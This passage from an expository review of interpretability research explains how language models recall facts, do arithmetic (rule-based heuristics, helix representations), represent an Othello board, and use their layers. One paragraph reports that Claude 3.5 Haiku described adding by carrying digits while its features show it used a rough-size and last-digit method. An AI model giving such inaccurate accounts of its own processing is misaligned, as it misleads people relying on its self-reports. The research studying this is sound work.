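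Other interventions affected the two steps separately. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but had little effect on the "Texas" features. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut to the answer alongside the two-step route, so the model does not depend on the intermediate result alone.

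The two studies found the same steps in different models and with different elements, which makes the result more convincing. However, Arora and colleagues were following up on the earlier study and knew its categories when they sorted their units, so the steering is stronger evidence than the matching groups. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes.

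### Rules for arithmetic

Addition can be done by an exact procedure, but researchers disagree about whether language models follow one. Many models process a number of up to three digits as a single token, so they cannot simply line up the digits as we do on paper.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For each operation, about 200 units in each of the 16 later layers of Llama 3 8B were enough for accurate answers. These units usually responded to simple patterns in the numbers. For example, one unit was highly active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range.

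No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose each of four rules adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits it. For 226 − 68, they might give:

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

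The researchers defined several types of rule, such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns. A unit matched a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those that fitted the rule. By this test, 91 percent of the 3,200 important units for each operation matched at least one rule. The researchers chose the rule types after looking at the units, so this percentage alone is weak evidence.

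Ablation gives better evidence. Removing all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. For any given problem, removing units from several rules that applied to it did much more damage than removing the same number of units from rules that did not apply. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier work found that ablating such units severely harms arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact.

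### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a single procedure instead. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that all three models represent a number *a* by its size and its position on four circles, with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

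These nine values describe a generalised helix, a curve that winds round the circles as the number grows. To add two numbers, the models would add their angles on each circle, using the Clock method from modular addition. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
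| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

As in modular addition, the extra circles make the right answer easier to distinguish, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 but 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix values for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new problem by 7.21. Using the actual activations for the new number raised it by 8.34, and using a description based on nine principal components raised it by 6.13. The hidden units' inputs also rose and fell with the expected periods. In layers 14 to 18, these inputs depended mainly on the two original numbers, and in later layers they depended mainly on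 the sum.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines two helices into a third, the central step of the Clock method. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. They acknowledge that Clock could be one of several methods working together.

### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The answer is 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

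When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But it had produced 95 using the same features for rough size and last digit as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in the training text and learned to do addition through a separate process.

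The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic questions. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal, it was active just before the publication year, 1995. The publication year equals the volume number plus the year before the journal was founded. Here those two numbers end in 6 and 9, so the publication year ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year became 1998.

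### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, and tries to connect them. The two camps' descriptions could apply to the same units. For example, a unit whose activation rises and falls every ten numbers can be most active when the answer ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a rule about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of a circle with period 10. Similarly, a wave with period 100 can supply the answer's rough size.

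In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours. They found 28 hidden units in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP units, that help with addition in all these tasks. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other MLP units to zero reduced it only to 86 percent.

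The 28 units fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each unit shifts the residual stream in a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on its activation. Within a group, these shifts add up to a vector that points to the answer's angle on that group's circle. The two units with period 2 track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. So each group computes one part of the sum, although its units look like separate rules when read individually.

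These results also bear on the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each unit in Llama's MLPs multiplies two numbers calculated from its input. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, in about 17 of the 28 units, one number depends on the starting point and the other on the amount added. In one unit, the first number is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number of hours added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. We can see this unit as an entry in an addition table or as a product of two waves, which the Clock method needs. But for ordinary sums, both numbers depend on both inputs, so the calculation is harder to separate.

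The best evidence for an intermediate step comes from swaps between tasks. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama is asked "What month is six months after August?", layer 18 computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Llama does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might be expected to move round that circle instead. When they moved the representation of the answer from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14. Across such swaps from month questions, it gave the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Moving 14 from an ordinary sum into a month question also produced "February".

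The model sometimes got the intermediate sum right but still gave the wrong answer. The swap revealed the correct sum for 63 percent of the month questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October. Rules that linked questions directly to months would not explain this.

Language models may not all add in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when a model learns addition from scratch, the way it splits numbers into tokens determines whether the periodic structure appears. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the one the model learns can depend on the optimiser, the method for updating the weights. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several longer numbers, where a model has to write the answer in pieces. The model's activations cluster by the digit it is about to write, and within each cluster they separate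 by the incoming carry. A model may therefore represent carries in long sums, even if it doesn't need them for short ones.

### A board learned from moves

The contrast between rules and algorithms also arises in a smaller transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained the transformer on lists of moves alone, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 percent.

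The researchers trained probes to predict the state of each square from the transformer's activations. Nonlinear probes recovered the whole board, but linear ones did not. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, showed that linear probes work if trained to predict "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the pieces of the player about to move.

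A disc that belongs to the current player is black on Black's turn and white on White's turn. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe cannot compute.

The transformer also uses its representation of the board to predict moves. When researchers edited the activations so that a probe read a different position, the transformer's predicted moves became legal for that position. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

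*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examines how the transformer works out the board and the legal moves. It describes 610 units that each detect one or more local patterns, which are arrangements of discs that make a move on a particular square legal. In three of the layers, such units covered 75.2 percent of the game's 1,036 relevant patterns under a strict test of accuracy, and 90.6 percent under a looser one. Ablating a pattern unit in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15 points, so those units normally make the move less likely.

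The rules for working out who owns each disc are less reliable. One rule applies when a player moves on square A4 and the next two squares in that row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. This can be wrong, but later layers usually correct it. The report concludes that the transformer most likely uses many independent rules like this one, but does not rule out a simpler algorithm alongside them.

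### What makes a set of rules an algorithm?

Separate local checks can still be part of an algorithm. A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that a short program for checking legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks when it runs. If a parallel machine did them all at once, they would look like unrelated rules. The reader suggested asking whether a short description can generate the whole list of checks. Theorists have a similar requirement for circuits. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so they require a single procedure that can produce the right circuit for every size.

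The 1,036 patterns in Othello meet this test. On a line of *L* squares, a legal move needs an empty square, then at least one opposing disc, then one of the player's own. There are (*L* − 1)(*L* − 2)/2 such arrangements in each direction. Each of the 16 rows and columns has 21 patterns in each direction, making 16 × 21 × 2 = 672, and the diagonals add another 364. One sentence of the rules therefore generates all 1,036 patterns. The pattern units could together carry out a simple algorithm in parallel, although it is unclear how the transformer handles the patterns that no unit detected reliably.

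No short description is known for the rules about who owns each disc. According to another comment on the report, the transformer cannot use the obvious algorithm, which is to track the flips move by move. The discs a move flips depend on who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips, and a game can have up to 60 moves. The transformer has only eight layers, and a layer that works out an earlier position cannot also use the result to work out the current one. Approximate rules that later layers correct may be close to the best that this architecture can do.

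Mistakes are a less reliable guide to whether a model follows an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues treat wrong answers as a sign that a model has no robust algorithm. In Llama 3 8B, more rule units matched the sums and other problems that the model got wrong, on average, than those it got right, but together these units supported the correct answer slightly less. A model that added angles imprecisely could fail in the same way. The bracket circuit follows one short procedure and still makes mistakes. It computes an average where the task requires a count, which is enough to predict which lists it will close incorrectly.

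## Are successive layers successive steps?

When Othello-GPT's later layers correct the rough estimates of earlier ones, they seem to be improving one answer rather than taking new steps. The layers of any deep network could work either way. If they work like lines of a program, layer 11 depends on what layer 10 computed, but if they mostly improve a shared answer, the network should still perform fairly well without layer 10.

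### A running sum

In a plain layered network, each layer's output replaces its input. Most modern deep networks instead have residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output:

*y*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ₋₁ + *f*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₋₁)

For three layers, this gives *y*₃ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₁) + *f*₃(*y*₂). The output is the sum of the original input and every layer's contribution. In a transformer, this running sum is the residual stream. If we delete layer 2, its term disappears and layer 3 receives a different input, but the other terms remain in the sum.

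The equation allows layers to be used in very different ways. Suppose three layers should produce the number 16:

- As successive steps, they start from 2, add 3, multiply by 4 and subtract 4.
- As refinements, they start from an estimate of 0 and close first a half, then three quarters, then a half of the remaining gap to 16.
- As separate contributions, they start from 0 and add 3, 6 and 7.

| Change | Successive steps | Refinements | Separate contributions |
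|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 → 5 → 20 → 16 | 0 → 8 → 14 → 15 | 0 → 3 → 9 → 16 |
| Delete layer 2 | 2 → 5 → 1 | 0 → 8 → 12 | 0 → 3 → 10 |
| Swap layers 1 and 2 | 2 → 8 → 11 → 7 | 0 → 12 → 14 → 15 | 0 → 6 → 9 → 16 |
| Replace layer 2 with a copy of layer 1 | 2 → 5 → 8 → 4 | 0 → 8 → 12 → 14 | 0 → 3 → 6 → 13 |

Swapping layers disrupts the step-by-step computation but leaves the other two results unchanged. If a network tolerates a swap, the order of those layers matters little, but they may still do entirely different jobs.

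### Deleting and swapping layers

The first experiments of this kind used image networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from trained networks without retraining them. Deleting any one layer from a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting a single block hardly changed accuracy, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. The residual network's error rose gradually as they shuffled its blocks more.

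Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. Data can pass through each block or around it, so *n* blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a block from the residual network leaves half of these paths intact, whereas the plain network has only one path. They compare the residual network to an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined.

This leaves open how a layer can work when the layers below it have changed. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, suggest that successive blocks estimate the same features. If *a*ₖ is a unit's value after block *k*, and *A* is the value it is converging to, then the average error should be zero after every block:

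E[*a*ₖ − *A*] = 0

They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four groups of blocks. In the first three groups, the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth, the early blocks underestimated the final values. On this account, a network still builds more abstract features in its deeper layers, but each level of abstraction takes a whole group of blocks.

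The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks. If *A* is the group's final output, the running sum would get closer to *A* with each block even if the blocks' contributions were unrelated and averaged zero, because fewer contributions would remain to be added.

Language models tolerate similar damage. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Outside the most sensitive layers, the models' top prediction stayed the same for 72 to 95 percent of tokens. Swapping did less harm than deleting, as in the last two columns of the table. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported a deletion test in which only the first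 layer was crucial.

However, swapping neighbouring layers is a mild test, because if each step of a procedure takes several layers, most swaps happen within a step. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping single layers did little harm to an ordinary language model, except near the input, but accuracy fell quickly as the swapped blocks grew longer. Swapping blocks of eight middle layers reduced it to chance. Models that had gained layers during training were less affected. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tested more drastic changes on models that make predictions from tables of data. Accuracy averaged 0.806 with the layers in their trained order, 0.682 in reverse order and 0.650 when shuffled. Order therefore matters over longer distances, even when neighbouring layers can be swapped.

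Two layers that can be swapped with little damage also aren't necessarily duplicates. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping two layers with replacing one with a copy of the other. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests disagreed about which layers were expendable, and removing the layers picked by the swap test did several times less damage than removing those picked by the copy test. The positions of these layers mattered less than what they contributed.

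### Stages made of many layers

Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages, each spread over several layers:

1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, an attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.
2. Middle layers build features of meaning. A probe that judges whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences is most accurate here.
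3. From about halfway, the layers turn these features into predictions. Hidden units that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and peak at about 85 percent of the model's depth.
4. In the last layers, units that lower the scores of unlikely tokens take over.

The researchers tracked the model's predictions with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output calculation to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the second stage these predictions were still very uncertain, although probes could already decode a good deal about meaning.

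The stages combine the two readings. Predictions depend on features that earlier stages built, while layers within a stage overlap enough that the model still works after two of them are swapped. But the boundaries are approximate, several stages can share a layer, and the averages may hide differences between tokens. "Building features of meaning" is also much vaguer than a step such as carrying a 1, so we can't learn from it what a particular layer computes.

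Overlapping layers can still be useful. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), part of a language model's prediction error falls in inverse proportion to its depth, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. If *n* estimates have independent errors with variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/*n*, so doubling the number of layers would halve that variance. However, recalling facts needed two groups of layers with different functions.

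### Do deeper models take more steps?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much layers depend on one another. They skipped a layer in Llama 3.1 70B and compared each later layer's contribution with its usual one:

change = ‖(*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ) − (*h̄*ₗ₊₁ − *h̄*ₗ)‖ / ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ‖

Here *h*ₗ is the residual stream before layer *l*, and the bar marks the run in which a layer is skipped. If a layer usually adds 10 to a single number and now adds 9, the change is 0.1.

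Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected them much less. It still changed the prediction for the current token, but had almost no effect on the model's processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The logit lens also showed the prediction settling in the second half. The layers in the second half therefore seem to adjust the current prediction largely independently, without computing intermediate results for later use.

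The researchers then asked whether harder problems use more depth. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect *e*ₗ on later tokens:

*d* = Σₗ *l* *e*ₗ / Σₗ *e*ₗ

If a model worked through a question one fact at a time, questions that require more facts should shift the weight to later layers and raise the score. The score did not rise with the number of facts required or with the difficulty of mathematics problems. However, each level had only 20 examples, and an average over all layers could miss a short chain of steps carried out by a few units.

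Deeper models also seem to spread the processing done by shallower ones over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the smaller model's 28 layers corresponded roughly to the middle of the larger model's 48. This is good evidence that the two models process their input in the same order, but the larger model could still have new steps in the part of its activations that the maps fail to predict.

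Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen models with up to 64 layers. They looked for the point where layers switch from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. In 35 of 36 combinations of model and task, the switch came between 56 and 75 percent of the way through the layers. Models did not switch later when they were trained to reason at length or given harder problems. But the researchers concede that some of their measures are unstable. One measure, based on the logit lens, placed the switch in the same small model at layer 1 for school mathematics and at layer 24 for competition problems.

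A model that reasons at length can also take more steps by writing an intermediate answer, which becomes input to every layer when the model produces the next token. The text can therefore hold a long procedure even if each pass through the layers does similar work.

How a model uses its depth also depends on its training. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, and in the few examples they examined, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on such problems mostly did not produce this effect.

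### When the order is forced

Within a single pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If a model works out Austin from Texas, it must represent Texas first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model trained on such two-step questions. Evidence for the intermediate answer was strong by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rose only after that layer.

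Longer questions don't always follow this pattern. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied activations from a question into a second prompt and recorded which answers the model then wrote. For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the first intermediate answer became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the final answer became readable first, at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the first intermediate answer still came before the final one, at average layers of 5.4 and 9.5.

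If the intermediate answers did not yet exist when the early answers appeared in Llama, the early answers cannot have been worked out from them. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve many facts associated with the question, including the final answer, and that later layers select among them. Alternatively, the intermediate answers may have been present earlier in a form their method could not detect.

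Models may have difficulty learning the two-step route. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could give a person's birth year when they first had to identify another person born in the same year, and found that most were close to guessing. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to show the ability, and they mostly lost it when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added.

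Even when each step of a computation needs the result of the one before, a network can use fewer layers than there are steps, because it can combine steps. Take the chain 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9. Following it one link at a time takes four rounds. A network can instead find in parallel, in the first round, that two links lead from 3 to 6 and two more from 6 to 9, and then join these results in the second. Eight links take three rounds, and each further doubling of the chain's length adds one.

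The number of layers still limits what a transformer can compute. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal about deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. A transformer can do this if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but a transformer of fixed depth can't, unless some standard conjectures are false. Such a proof can show that a transformer has too few layers for a task, but not how a trained transformer with enough layers uses them.

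### One block, many passes

Looped transformers make this difference easier to study, because they reuse the same layers. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) gives the number of layers that the data pass through as

*D* = *L*_in + *k* *L*_rec + *L*_out

where a block of *L*_rec layers runs *k* times between separate input and output layers. The model Huginn, for example, has two input layers, four repeated layers and two output layers, as *LoopCD* (2026) describes. With 32 repetitions, its eight distinct layers give a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

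Sesodia and colleagues trained small models to follow up to 15 links round a ring of 16 points, given the links in shuffled order. A looped model ran a block of four layers eight times, and an ordinary model had 32 separate layers, so both had a depth of 32. With the same training settings, the looped model learned the task in all five runs and the ordinary one in none. With smaller training steps, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five runs.

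The two successful models used their layers differently. For a chain of four links, each point in the looped model became readable to probes a few layers after the previous one, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In the ordinary model, all four points after the start became readable only between layers 26 and 30. The researchers also replaced the looped model's intermediate state with one from a run that started at a different point, and found that the model used these states to reach its answer. Two models of equal depth can therefore solve the same task in very different sequences of steps, although the ordinary model may have held results before layer 26 in a form that linear probes missed.

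No model with a depth of eight or less learned the task in these training runs, but this does not prove that such models cannot do it.

Looped language models often refine a result instead of carrying out new steps. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four of them. In most, each pass through the looped block repeated the stages of an ordinary model, or at least its middle stages. In three of the four, the activations approached a fixed point, where another pass changes almost nothing. For example, applying the rule *x* → 0.5*x* + 4 repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8. The 4 stands for the original input, which these three models add back on every pass. Near the fixed point, extra passes cannot be carrying out new steps. The fourth model, Ouro, does not add the input back, and its activations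 kept drifting.

In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) let the model select which layer to run next. On sudoku and maze puzzles, different orders of layers carried out different solution strategies, and the researchers could make the model use a particular strategy by imposing the corresponding order. In this model, the sequence of layers behaves like a program that the model selects for each problem.
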